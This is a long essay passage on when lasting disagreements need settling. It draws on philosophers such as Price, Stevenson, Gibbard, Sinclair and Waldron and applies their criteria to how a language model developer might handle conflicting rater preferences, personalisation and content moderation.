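Price returned to the exchange in 2026 with a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams that he wishes he had known when he wrote his reply. An "imaginary genealogy" is an invented story about how a practice arose, told to show what the practice is for. Williams's model was Edward Craig's account of why people would want a concept of knowledge, but he declined to give a similar account of truth, partly because Donald Davidson had argued that truth is too basic to define. Price thinks Williams was wrong to decline, since you can explain what a concept is for without defining it.

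In Price's story, early speakers already praised and blamed each other for other kinds of behaviour. They only had to start praising speakers they agreed with and blaming those they disagreed with, treating disagreement as a sign of the other person's fault.

The story makes it plausible that this habit is important, and Rorty never really disputed that in his reply. It is less clear that the habit is separate from justification. Rorty could say that the Mo'ans lack an audience they have to satisfy, and that satisfying an audience is already part of giving reasons. The carter's case gives Price some support, because the carter's evidence was good by anyone's standards and people would still say he was wrong. But Rorty could reply that they only mean somebody now has better evidence.

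This dispute matters more for the theory of truth than for the question of which disagreements to settle, because Rorty's projects of shared interest are largely the cases where Price thinks people are in the same boat. Both would expect the villagers to argue about the bridge.

### Restaurants and ice cream

Kaspers accepts most of Price's account of bridges and science but thinks Price applies it too widely. He distinguishes shared inquiry, in which the beliefs that are best for one person are generally best for everyone, from personal inquiry, in which they are not. He argues that only shared inquiry should aim at truth, because only there do people benefit from their beliefs converging.

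Kaspers's example of personal inquiry is an imaginary restaurant called the Yellow Pigtail. Believing that it serves exquisite food may lead one person to many happy evenings and another to many bad ones. Each wants to find food that they will enjoy themselves. If people reached a lasting consensus on the restaurant, many of them would eat worse. Kaspers concludes that we already behave like the Mo'ans on matters of taste, and that we are right to do so.

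According to Kaspers, Price held a similar view in 1988, when he used taste as an example of a subject on which the truth norm has little force. Price has since changed his mind and now applies the norm to all assertions. His reason is that English speakers have two ways to talk about pistachio ice cream. They can say "I like it", which nobody will contest, or "It's tasty", which somebody may. If they had no interest in disagreeing about taste, the second form would be pointless.

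Price accepts that these arguments often lead nowhere. When they do, the speaker can fall back on "Well, I like it, at any rate", which Price calls an escape hatch. Price's *Global Expressivism and Alethic Pluralism* (2022) compares his view with Crispin Wright's view that two people can disagree about whether sushi is delicious without either being at fault. Price thinks taste feels subjective because people use the escape hatch so often and so easily.

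Kaspers explains the escape hatch differently. Someone who says that pistachio ice cream is tasty invites others to ask why. If they object that it is an off-putting green and tastes nothing like pistachios, a speaker who can't think of an answer can say "I still like it" and no longer has to give reasons. On this reading, the speaker escapes the norm of justification, and truth is not involved. He adds that scientists who disagree run more tests, whereas nobody expects people to agree about pistachio ice cream by eating more of it.

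He also thinks arguments about taste can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. Giving reasons helps people notice patterns in what they like, which helps them and their friends predict whether they will enjoy something new.

Kaspers is persuasive about why such conversations can be worth having, but the Yellow Pigtail example favors his argument. He assumes, without giving evidence, that people's appetites rarely overlap enough for agreement to be useful. People do read restaurant reviews by strangers, which would be a waste of time if a stranger's enjoyment didn't help predict their own. A belief about a restaurant probably falls between the bridge and stew examples. Price's escape hatch handles this quite well, since it lets people start arguing and stop when they find that they simply like different things.

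Kaspers argues that it is safer to go on treating every disagreement in shared inquiry as a sign that someone is wrong. He considers the possibility that two rival theories fit all the evidence there could ever be and are equally useful in practice, which would make choosing between them a matter of preference. But he thinks inquirers can never know that they have reached that point, and overconfident people would claim to have reached it as soon as somebody disagreed with them.

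People can't always find out who is wrong in a disagreement. Kaspers accepts that some facts about the distant past are lost for good. Two historians who disagree about the date of an undocumented battle can't both be right, but they may have no way to settle the question. Recognising this can keep them from wasting years on it, and should also make each less sure of their preferred date.

### Moral judgments

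Moral judgments are awkward for both philosophers. People who believe it is wrong to hit a dog, for example, don't hit dogs and usually object when others do. The Same Boat Property would have us ask whether acting on this belief is useful to the people who hold it. That seems the wrong question, since they are concerned about the dog. If a man could make money by beating dogs, that would not show that the belief was mistaken in his case.

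Asking instead whether the belief does good overall may not settle the matter, because two people who disagree about the morality of abortion may also disagree about what counts as a good result and whose interests to include. The carters didn't have this problem because they all agreed that losing a cart was bad.

People don't treat moral disagreements like disagreements about stew. Someone arguing about cruelty can say "Well, I disapprove of it, at any rate," but people mostly don't want to retreat to that, and it rarely ends the argument. Kaspers's distinction between personal and shared inquiry doesn't help much. Moral inquiry is hardly personal in his sense, since few people are looking for the moral beliefs that suit them best. But to call it shared, we would have to know that everyone stands to gain from the same answer, which is often what they disagree about.

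One response is that moral judgments aren't beliefs about facts. Emotivists, for example, hold that they express approval or disapproval. *Facts and the Function of Truth, Extended Edition* (Price, 2024) describes one consideration in favour of such theories. If "this is good" merely reported a fact, we would have to explain why people who believe it normally also want the thing. That is easy to explain if saying "this is good" expresses the wanting.

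But if moral judgments express attitudes, the Same Boat Property gives us no general reason to expect one attitude to serve everybody. Ellis's account is more useful here because he included values among the things people need to share in order to act together. People may need to agree on a rule about dogs or abortion even if neither side could ever show the other to be mistaken. This practical need is a different reason to settle disagreements from Price's, and it allows for methods, such as a village voting on its rules, that would be out of place in deciding whether a bridge is safe. Other philosophers begin from this need and from the conflicts of attitude and action that create it.

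### Partly shared stakes

Many questions fall somewhere between the bridge and the stew, because people share some of the stakes and not others. The Same Boat Property allows for a few exceptions, since a belief's effects need only be *predominantly* similar across the community. Price doesn't say how many exceptions are too many, or whether it matters how badly the belief affects the people who are exceptions. For example, the belief that peanuts are safe to eat is useful to most people but could kill a few who are allergic.

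Sometimes people's interests seem to clash partly because a claim leaves out whom it is about, and a more exact statement solves the problem. "Peanuts are safe for people without an allergy" is useful to everyone, including people who have one. "The Yellow Pigtail puts chilli in everything" is equally helpful to people who love chilli and people who can't stand it.

Drawing on his doctoral work on probability, Price argues that the same remedy can be taken too far. Suppose one person has heard a weather forecast and says it will probably rain, while another has seen only a clear sky and says it probably won't. Price calls this a no-fault disagreement because each judged sensibly from the evidence they had. We could add "given what I know" to both statements, but then the two speakers would no longer disagree. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher, compared such exchanges to one person saying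 "I went to Grantchester" and another saying "I didn't". If we add "given all the evidence there is" instead, they are talking about evidence that neither of them has.

Talking would still help them, because the one who heard the forecast can tell the other, and both will then know whether to take a coat. So a disagreement can be worth settling even when nobody is at fault, if the people involved have different information and would benefit from the same answer.

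Better information won't settle every disagreement. Suppose a village is considering a bypass that would make the main street quieter but take two farmers' best fields. Everyone has good reason to argue about how much traffic the bypass would carry until they agree, since a wrong estimate could mislead any of them. Even then, they may disagree about whether to build it, because some of them would benefit and others would lose. A shopkeeper on the main street can honestly say the bypass is worth it for them while a farmer honestly says the opposite, but the village can't build the bypass and also let the farmer keep the fields.

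## When two views call for incompatible actions

The shopkeeper and the farmer could agree on every fact about the bypass and still disagree about whether to build it. Several philosophers have tried to explain disagreements like this in terms of what people want or do rather than what they believe.

Two people's positions can clash in at least three ways:

- Their claims can't both be true. One says a battle took place in 1340, the other says 1346.
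- Their attitudes can't both get what they are for. One wants to spend the evening at home with the other, who wants them both to go out.
- Nobody could follow both of the courses of action they recommend. One tells a friend to take a job, the other tells her to turn it down.

In *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, Finlay (2014) imagines a kidnapper who forces Angie to choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her head and fire once. Angie knows that the left gun holds one bullet and the right gun three, so her chance of being shot is 1 in 6 with the left and 1 in 2 with the right. She concludes that she ought to use the left. Bertie, another captive, knows that five people have already fired the left gun and survived, and that nobody spun the cylinder in between, so its next shot will be lethal. He only has time to whisper that she ought to use the right gun.

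Finlay thinks such "ought" claims are about what is most likely to achieve some goal, given certain information. If so, Angie and Bertie are both correct, because they rely on different information. They also both want her to live, but she can fire only one gun. For Finlay, they disagree because they express conflicting preferences about which gun she should use.

### From conflicting wishes to conflicting policies

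The idea that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief comes largely from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson. In his example from 1944, two people are deciding where to have dinner. One wants Chinese food and the other wants Indian, although they agree about the prices, the menus and the service. Stevenson considered this a disagreement and thought it would end when both wanted to go to the same place.

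This idea was useful to the emotivists and other expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval, and don't describe facts. If "abortion is wrong" only expresses disapproval, two people who differ over it aren't making incompatible factual claims, so expressivists need another account of how they disagree. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, adopted Stevenson's account. If he wants to allow smoking in the house and his wife wants to forbid it, they disagree because only one of them can have their way.

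Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, object that this counts too many people as disagreeing. Two badminton opponents both want to win and only one can, but it would be odd to say they disagree. Stevenson sometimes added that at least one person must have a motive for changing the other's attitude, but that excludes some people who do disagree. If a smoker thinks she ought to go on smoking and an acquaintance thinks she ought to quit, they disagree even if the acquaintance dislikes her and hopes she never changes her mind.

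Allan Gibbard proposed that to judge what someone ought to do is to plan what to do in that person's situation. On this view the badminton players don't disagree, since each would also plan to win from the other side of the net. But suppose Linda, who is pro-life, plans never to have an abortion, and Isha, who is pro-choice, doesn't rule it out. Both women can carry out their plans. Gibbard acknowledged that such a difference can look like a difference in hair color rather than a disagreement. He answered that people benefit from treating each other's plans as worth learning from, but conceded that this might stop being true if they reached a complete impasse.

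Michael Ridge instead holds that two people disagree if nobody could rationally follow both pieces of advice they would honestly give. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer reply that people don't always advise what they think is right. Someone may believe that a killing would be wrong but not advise against it, because they think the would-be killer has to reach that conclusion for herself.

Neil Sinclair's practical expressivism is a more recent version of this approach. *Practical expressivism* describes morality as a coordination device that people use to build and maintain mutually beneficial patterns of behaviour. According to its chapter *Moral Disagreement and Reason-Giving*, moral attitudes function to promote such patterns, so people disagree morally when they are committed to "incompatible policies of action and reaction". Such a policy covers how to respond to other people's conduct as well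 as how to behave oneself. If Linda only plans not to have an abortion, her plan is compatible with Isha's. If she also thinks that no woman should have one and that people should condemn those who do, she and Isha have incompatible policies even if neither ever becomes pregnant.

Sinclair's account of moral disagreement is part of a general theory on which two people disagree if their states of mind can't all fulfil their functions. In a mostly favourable review, also called *Practical Expressivism*, Köhler (2022) doubts this theory. Suppose that beliefs have the function of being true and desires have the function of bringing about what is desired. Then someone who believes a team will lose disagrees with someone who wants it to win, which is absurd. If the function of a desire is only to get people to act, then two people with opposite desires can both be moved to act, so on this theory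 they don't disagree. Köhler's objection is a problem for Sinclair's general theory, but we can often recognise incompatible policies without knowing what beliefs and desires are for.

### Disagreement without fault

Asking whether anyone has made a mistake is a more familiar way to decide which disagreements can stand than asking whether the views call for incompatible actions. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully.

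There is a short argument that this is impossible:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel avoids the conclusion that one side must be mistaken, because he makes truth relative to a perspective. On his view, a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, and people can have different perspectives on art. But the number of chairs in a room is the same from everyone's perspective, so if two people disagree about it, one of them must be wrong.

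Kölbel uses this to answer Price. He accepts that people argue because they assume one of them must be mistaken, and that such arguments are useful. But he thinks speakers of the best language would make this assumption about some subjects and not others. To think that sardines are tasty is partly to be disposed to eat them, and whether that disposition suits someone depends on that person's constitution. He says it would be "crazy" to insist that everybody agree.

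Kaspers drew a similar line with his imaginary restaurant. But whether anyone is at fault is a separate question from whether the disagreement needs settling. *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair, 2014) discusses an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather see a film. Neither preference is mistaken, but the friends still have to choose. Historians who date the battle to different years can go on disagreeing for the rest of their careers, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

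### Disagreements about words

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can genuinely disagree while meaning different things by the same word, even when it looks as if defining their terms would end the dispute. They discuss R. M. Hare's 1952 story about a missionary who calls people good if they are meek and gentle, and islanders who call people good if they are bold and collect many scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell reject the story's stereotype of native peoples.) Hare concluded that both sides must mean the same thing by "good", because otherwise they would not be disagreeing.

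Plunkett and Sundell think Hare's inference is a mistake. Even if the two sides mean different things, they may disagree about which meaning people should give the word. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses "good" in the way they favour, and so puts pressure on the other to do the same, though neither openly discusses the word.

Suppose a village bans carts from its bridge, and two people disagree about whether a handcart counts as a cart. Both know what it weighs and how many wheels it has. In conversation, they can each use the word as they like. But when the bridge keeper is about to turn someone away, they are disagreeing about who may cross, and the keeper needs an answer. A definition would give him one, but they disagree about which definition to choose. The psychiatrists who scored "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" so differently may likewise have disagreed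 about what the term should cover.

### The criterion as an argument

These cases suggest a practical test for lasting disagreements, the ones that remain when people are asked the same question again:

1. People need to settle a disagreement only if leaving it open would prevent them from doing something they need to do.
2. If their positions call for incompatible actions, leaving it open will prevent this.
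3. If their positions call for compatible actions, everyone can act on their own view.
4. So a lasting disagreement needs settling if the positions call for incompatible actions, and otherwise it can stand.

People can have real disagreements when there is nothing left to do, which is one worry about limiting the need for resolution to practical cases. Finlay continues his story with a detective, Connie, who visits Angie in hospital after Angie fired the gun on the left and survived by a fluke. Connie can tell her that she was mistaken and ought to have used the one on the right. Connie could also say that Angie was right, meaning that she chose sensibly given what she knew. Connie disagrees with Angie's decision only in the first remark, and neither remark can change which gun Angie fired.

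This is a good objection to defining disagreement by incompatible actions, but it doesn't show that Connie and Angie need to agree. The two historians don't need to agree either, because they can publish rival books. If a museum wants to put the date of the battle on a sign, it can print both dates with a question mark.

The carters should still find out whether the bridge is safe before anyone needs to cross it. Price's Same Boat Property is useful here because it picks out beliefs that are likely to help or harm everyone who later relies on them. When deciding whether a disagreement needs to be resolved, people should therefore consider the actions they can reasonably expect to take later.

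Incompatible actions can create a conflict where there is no disagreement, so it is hard to defend the claim that they always create a need to settle one. Two passengers who want the last seat on a bus can't both sit in it, but each may think the other has an equally good reason for wanting it. They need a way to decide who sits down, such as first come, first served, but neither has to change any opinion.

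It matters whether people want incompatible results or have to take incompatible actions. Two badminton players can't both win, but they can both try to, so nobody needs to decide between them. Agreeing on the winner beforehand would ruin the game. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, mention someone who wishes there were more stars in the sky and someone who likes it as it is. Their wishes conflict, but neither can change the number of stars.

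Another of Manne and Sobel's examples is more troublesome. You want to eat Brussels sprouts, and someone else wants you to eat dog food. If they sincerely think you ought to, the two positions call for incompatible dinners, but nobody would say that you need to reach a settlement, because your dinner is your own business. We can save the claim by saying that people have already settled such matters by letting each adult choose what to eat. Many disagreements are harmless because such an arrangement is in place. This doesn't help when people disagree about the arrangement itself. If Linda thinks that no woman should have an abortion, she won't regard leaving the choice to each woman as a neutral solution.

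It also isn't clear that disagreements can stand whenever everyone can act on their own view. Suppose a man beats his dog, and his neighbour thinks that hitting dogs is wrong and never hits hers. Both can carry on as they are. But she also thinks he should stop, and on Sinclair's account their policies are incompatible.

If we count everything that people want others to do, almost every moral disagreement involves incompatible actions, which seems far too broad. Many vegetarians, for example, think that nobody should eat meat, yet they live and work with people who do, and usually nobody demands a settlement. But if we count only what each person does, we leave out disagreements about cruelty to dogs. The idea of incompatible actions doesn't by itself determine which actions to count.

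### What the people are trying to do together

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer offer an account that avoids some of these problems. They say that two people disagree if and only if:

- they have different attitudes;
- they share a project that sets standards for forming and keeping such attitudes; and
- given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has a reason to change.

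In one example, Alice and Bob are painting a fence together, but Alice intends to paint it entirely green and Bob wants it blue. They can't finish the job unless someone gives way, so at least one of them has a reason to change plans. Badminton opponents also share a project, but it gives neither of them a reason to stop wanting to win. People who prefer different restaurants disagree if they plan to eat together, because they can't do that unless someone gives way.

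The account also covers disagreement about facts. If one person believes that London is the capital of Kenya and another believes that it isn't, one of them must be wrong. If they share the project of finding the truth, that person has a reason to change their mind. They need not know each other or work together, so historians can disagree about a battle even when neither has to act on the answer.

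This seems a better account of disagreement than those based only on conflicting wishes, plans or advice, because it explains why the same kind of clash matters in some settings and not in others. Its weakness is that people may disagree about what project they share and what it requires. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer accept this. They think that saying two people disagree is partly a judgment about what reasons those people have, and that an expressivist who adopts their theory should deny that there is always a plain fact about whether people disagree. They see this as an advantage, since it explains why observers argue about whether people at a complete impasse still disagree. But before we can tell whether the man and his neighbour have to settle anything, we have to decide whether they share the project of finding rules to live by.

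The account is also about when people disagree, and not every disagreement needs settling. Someone may have a reason to change a belief about a medieval battle and never get around to it. Adding the idea of a shared project improves the criterion. A lasting disagreement needs settling when people have to do something together or live with one outcome, and their positions call for incompatible ways of doing it. The vegetarian and the meat-eater can continue to disagree if they cook for themselves, but they need to decide something if they are planning a single menu for a wedding.

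### Deciding what to do without agreeing

As with raters, settling what people will do is different from settling what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Laksha, a doctor who must choose between surgery and continuing a patient's medication. Her colleagues favor different options, and all of them consider it a close call. Laksha should probably suspend judgment about which option is better, but she can't avoid choosing a treatment, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates.

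People who need a joint decision don't always have to settle it by a method that treats both views equally. Enoch thinks that the friends choosing between tennis and a film should use a fair method, such as tossing a coin. But suppose two people must decide together whether to do something that will cause dogs serious pain, and one thinks there is nothing wrong with it. Enoch says the other may refuse to toss a coin and insist on sparing the dogs. The contrast suggests that moral judgments aren't just preferences, and Enoch uses it to argue against expressivism.

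Sinclair agrees about the dogs but denies that this refutes expressivism. He thinks people may stand their ground, at least sometimes, on concerns that they have reflected on, consider very important, would be very reluctant to give up and hope others will come to share. In his example, two nations claim the same river island, which is central to both their histories. Even if neither has the better claim, each may refuse to settle the dispute by tossing a coin, and holding out may give them time to find a better solution, such as joint sovereignty.

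So people can sometimes leave a disagreement open for a while even when they want incompatible things. But Sinclair is discussing cases where standing firm has no seriously bad consequences, and Laksha's patient shows why that condition is important. Waiting is also a course of action, and it may suit a nation that already occupies the island.

Manne and Sobel doubt that moral disagreements are special in this respect. They imagine two people who can save a child only if they act together. Both think saving the child matters most, but each thinks a different method of rescue would be slightly better morally. They have argued and still disagree. Manne and Sobel think they should toss a coin, which seems right. The case suggests that people should compromise when failing to act together would be much worse than acting on the other person's view. The person who loses the toss can help with the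 rescue and still think their own method was better.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks that politics generally works like this. In his 1999 book *Law and Disagreement*, he uses the term "the circumstances of politics" for situations in which the members of a group feel they need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. They need a procedure for deciding only when both conditions hold, because otherwise they would already agree or could go their separate ways. Waldron doesn't expect discussion to remove disagreements about justice, even among reasonable people. He defends majority voting partly because it lets a group act without pretending that the losing side has changed its mind or never had a serious case.

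A vote can therefore settle whether the village builds the bypass without showing that the farmer was wrong to oppose it. He can keep opposing it and campaign for a different decision next time, although by then he may have lost his fields. Waldron's view can also be applied to the man who beats his dog. The question becomes whether the community needs one rule for how people treat animals, and it can decide that it does without first agreeing on why cruelty is wrong. But people can disagree about whether they need a common rule and who should get a vote, so the circumstances of politics still leave it hard to say where a shared project begins.

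In *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement*, Ariadna Pop (2013) argues that it is irrational not to tolerate another person's view when nobody can show that either view is mistaken. But someone who thinks that abortion is permissible can't add the opposite view to their own, because they would then have incompatible plans for action. They can accept that the other person isn't making a demonstrable mistake and still vote against them.

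Sometimes people can avoid a vote because they support the same action for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems and others because they hope rare plants will yield medicines. Sunstein thinks judges often decide cases this way, agreeing on the result and perhaps a modest reason for it while leaving deeper questions alone. They can then do their work without first settling what justice is, and they don't have to tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs are false.

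Sunstein points out that people may also accept an abstract principle, such as equality, and disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Agreeing on the principle may help them draft a constitution, but it doesn't settle what a judge should do when two citizens both appeal to equality.

People who agree on an action for different reasons may disagree about what to do when circumstances change. Suppose a dam would wipe out a beetle that has no medical use and makes no difference to its ecosystem. People who care about duties to nature will still want to protect it, but those who wanted to protect species as a source of medicines may prefer the dam.

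## Applying the test to a model that serves many people

A village either builds a bypass or doesn't, and everyone who lives there gets the same result. A language model responds to each user separately, so it can write a long answer for one person and a short one for another. It may therefore be able to meet demands that would be incompatible if everyone had to get the same answer.

To apply the philosophers' criterion to a model, a developer therefore has to work out whether the model could do anything that would satisfy the people who disagree. The three questions below are one way to do this when there is a lasting disagreement about how a model should answer a particular prompt. They were devised for this reference, and nobody has tested them.

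1. Would one answer do for everyone? Each rater has an acceptable set, which contains all the answers they could live with, whether or not they are favourites. If the sets overlap, the model can give an answer from the overlap.
2. If not, can the model give different people different answers? It can if it knows who wants which, and if giving people the answers they want affects nobody else.
3. If not, who should decide? The demands are now incompatible, and the model will do something whether or not anyone has chosen what.

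If *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the acceptable sets of *n* raters, one answer is acceptable to all of them when *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ contains at least one answer. This condition is hard to meet with many raters. If each rater independently has a 95% chance of accepting the best available answer, the chance that all of them accept it is 86% for three raters but only 0.6% for 100. In practice, a developer has to look for an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and decide how many objections to tolerate and whose.

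### The four comparisons

The raters in the date comparison disagree about a fact, but presumably each wants the model to give the right date. Their acceptable sets overlap on that date even before anyone knows what it is, so the developer should look it up. Giving each user the date they already believe would help nobody. If the evidence is lost, the model can give both dates and explain why it is uncertain which is right.

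Two different answers can both be right, as in the example of Malaysia's independence in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. An answer that gives both dates and explains the difference would probably suit everyone, but raters can't choose it if they see only one answer with 1957 and another with 1963. A developer looking for an answer that everyone would accept should therefore consider answers that no rater has seen.

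In the length comparison, a short answer that offers to give more detail may be enough for everybody. If it isn't, the disagreement can still stand, because users can say how long they want their answers and one person's long answers don't harm anyone else. The disagreement needs to be resolved if several people have to use the same answer. For example, a hospital manager who asks for a notice about fire exits will get one notice, which all the staff will have to use however much detail they like.

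Raters in the dose comparison choose between a number and a refusal, but many of them might accept something in between, such as the maximum on the packet with a warning about overdoses and advice on when to call a doctor. Some may still reject any answer that contains the number because a few of the people who ask are planning to harm themselves, while others may reject any answer that leaves it out because most people who ask are trying to take the medicine safely.

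Giving different users different answers won't satisfy these raters. The model can't reliably tell why someone is asking. The raters who favour a refusal also want the model to withhold the number from other people, so a setting that hid such answers only from those raters wouldn't address their concern. If no middle answer is widely acceptable, somebody has to decide which answer the model gives.

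Small changes to the dose prompt can change this verdict. If the model serves only logged-in hospital pharmacists, raters who were worried about the public may no longer object to giving the number. If the user says the medicine is for someone who won't know they are taking it, nearly every rater would probably want a refusal, so the disagreement would disappear.

In the abortion comparison, an answer that fairly sets out the main arguments may be acceptable to most people on both sides. They would then agree on what the model should say while still disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong. But some raters will think an even-handed answer is a moral failure, because they believe abortion is a grave wrong or a basic right.

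The model could instead agree with each user about abortion. Some raters will say that this affects only the user, but those who believe that abortion kills a person will say that it also affects the person killed. The raters therefore disagree about whether there is a third party, and the question about separate answers can't settle that. This makes the abortion verdict the least secure of the four. The even-handed answer is good enough if enough people can tolerate it. Otherwise someone has to decide, and the losing side may reject the grounds of the decision as well as the result.

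A developer may not want to settle these disagreements. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's published rules for its models, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. That concern is a good reason to look hard for overlap and for ways to let users choose, but it doesn't help when a model must either give the dose or withhold it.

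### People outside the conversation

Third parties are easiest to see when a user wants help against them. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate and write criteria for good answers to contested prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

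On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection in a neutral tone, without scolding the user. A developer could treat the disagreement over tone much like the one over length, since it mainly concerns how to talk to the manager. The question of whether to help him is different because it also affects the women he would turn away, who aren't in the conversation. An answer tailored to his wishes would please him but harm them. On average, participants opposed helping him even if the advice stayed within the law.

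Many of the criteria in CoVal conflict, so no single answer could meet them all. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and about 95% of prompts ended up with four. This shows that a developer can usually find compatible criteria by dropping the ones that clash, but it doesn't show that the people whose criteria were dropped would accept the resulting answer. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

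### What separate answers require

Separate answers work only if the developer or the user can steer the model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) distinguishes companies that can commit to different conversation rules for different users from those that offer everyone the same rules, as with open-weight models that anyone can download. A model with one set of rules can still write less when a user asks, but it can't adapt to wishes the user hasn't expressed.

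Steering may also work better for some people than for others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes tests in which models adapted more readily to users who put others' welfare first than to users who valued their own success or power. Personalisation improved the fit for both groups, but a gap remained.

Even when each user gets a separate answer, they usually share a trained model, so one person's data can change what another person gets. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines this effect as

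$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat{\theta}) - U_m(\hat{\theta}_{-n})$$

Here *U*ₘ is how well the model serves person *m*. The first term is for a model trained on everyone's data, and the second is for a model trained without person *n*'s. If the votes of people who like long answers make the shared model wordier, Γ is negative for someone who likes short ones. To leave the disagreement over length open, a developer has to keep the two groups' preferences apart or give users a control that works; private conversations alone are not enough.

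*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but argues that personalised systems must still preserve universal standards. People may disagree about which standards are universal.

### When the action is explicit

Raters who choose between two chatbot answers rarely say what they want done about other people's conversations. Content moderation is a clearer case. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023) asked people what social media platforms should do about 368 news articles, many of them from dubious sources. A platform could label an article as misleading, show it to fewer people, or remove it.

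Each article received 54 ratings from a pool of 500 American raters, with 18 each from liberals, conservatives and others. Before rating an article, people had to read it and link to evidence from another site. They then judged how misleading it was and how harmful it would be for people to be misinformed about its topic. Finally, they said separately whether they wanted each of the three actions.

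| Action | Share of ratings in favour | Articles with a majority in favour | Average share who disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 34% | 104 | 23.6% |
| Reduce | 27% | 70 | 21.1% |
| Remove | 12% | 12 | 11.1% |

The raters disagreed a good deal. On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label. The lower figure for removal mostly reflects articles that hardly anyone wanted to remove. Never removing anything would have gone against 11.9% of ratings on average, barely more than following the majority on each article. Of the 12 articles that a majority wanted to remove, only one was an article that more than 70% of raters wanted removed.

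Political differences explain only part of this disagreement. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on about the same number of articles, although each side was harder on sources that favoured the other. But around a fifth of liberals and more than a fifth of conservatives disagreed with the majority of their own side about labels and reduced distribution.

A label looks like a promising compromise, though the study measured only which actions people wanted, not which they would accept. Whenever a majority wanted to reduce an article's distribution, a majority also wanted to label it. For a satirical story about Bill Clinton, 78% wanted a label, 50% wanted to reduce its distribution and 38% wanted to remove it. The results don't show whether the 38% would have accepted a label instead of removal, or whether the 22% who didn't want a label would have accepted one.

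A platform could show labels only to users who want them. Removing an article is more like the dose comparison, because someone who wants it removed is probably worried about its effect on other readers.

Doing nothing is also an action, so someone has to choose the default as well as the voting rule. Major platforms let an article spread unless someone decides to stop it, but Atreja and colleagues point out that a platform could instead limit the spread of everything until someone decides otherwise. Suppose 60% of raters want to limit an article, and any departure from the default needs a two-thirds majority. The article will spread if the default is to allow it and stay limited if the default is to limit it, although the raters' views are the same.

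A robot that helps two people at once is even less able to please everyone. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a robot to choose when a caregiver and an older patient disagree. The robot runs tests of physical frailty, and if one goes wrong, it can either repeat the test or not, so it can't follow both people's preferences when they differ.

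Each reason for or against repeating the test starts with a base score, usually 0.5. The robot combines these reasons to calculate the strength of each option. If *b* is an option's own base score and *E* is the total strength of the reasons for it minus the total strength of the reasons against it, then

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} b + (1-b)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] b - b\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

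In one example, the caregiver has two reasons for repeating tests and the patient, who is short of time, has one reason against it. For repeating, *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating gets 0.4, so the robot would repeat a test. Then the patient loses their balance, and the risk of falling becomes a second reason against repeating, with a strength of 0.6. *E* is now −0.1 and the strength of repeating falls to 0.495, just below the 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot moves on.

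The result depends largely on the reasons and scores the designers put in. Civit and colleagues ran the method on every combination of reasons for the reverse case, in which the patient wants to repeat a test and the caregiver doesn't. The robot refused in 92% of them, largely because of the risk of falling. These were calculations, not a trial with patients. Civit and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to caregivers' reasons might make medical sense but could override patients' autonomy.

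Civit and colleagues count two users as being in conflict if they have different favourites, even when neither rejects the other's. If both users would accept either option, their acceptable sets overlap, and the robot could toss a coin. To tell this case from a real conflict, the robot would need to know what each person rejects, and preference data for language models rarely include that information.

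### What raters' choices leave out

The philosophers' examples are mostly about people who act on their views, such as the carter who may lose a cart if he is wrong about the bridge. A rater who is wrong about a dose loses nothing, because somebody else will take the medicine. In CoVal, for instance, participants judged prompts from a hypothetical user. Raters' own actions therefore almost never conflict. What they want the model to do may be incompatible, but a developer can't always tell what they want from a vote for one answer.

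A rater who picks the shorter answer may be acting on a taste for short answers, a belief that users find them clearer, or a rule for everyone that a model should never waste people's time. Only the rule conflicts with letting other users have long answers.

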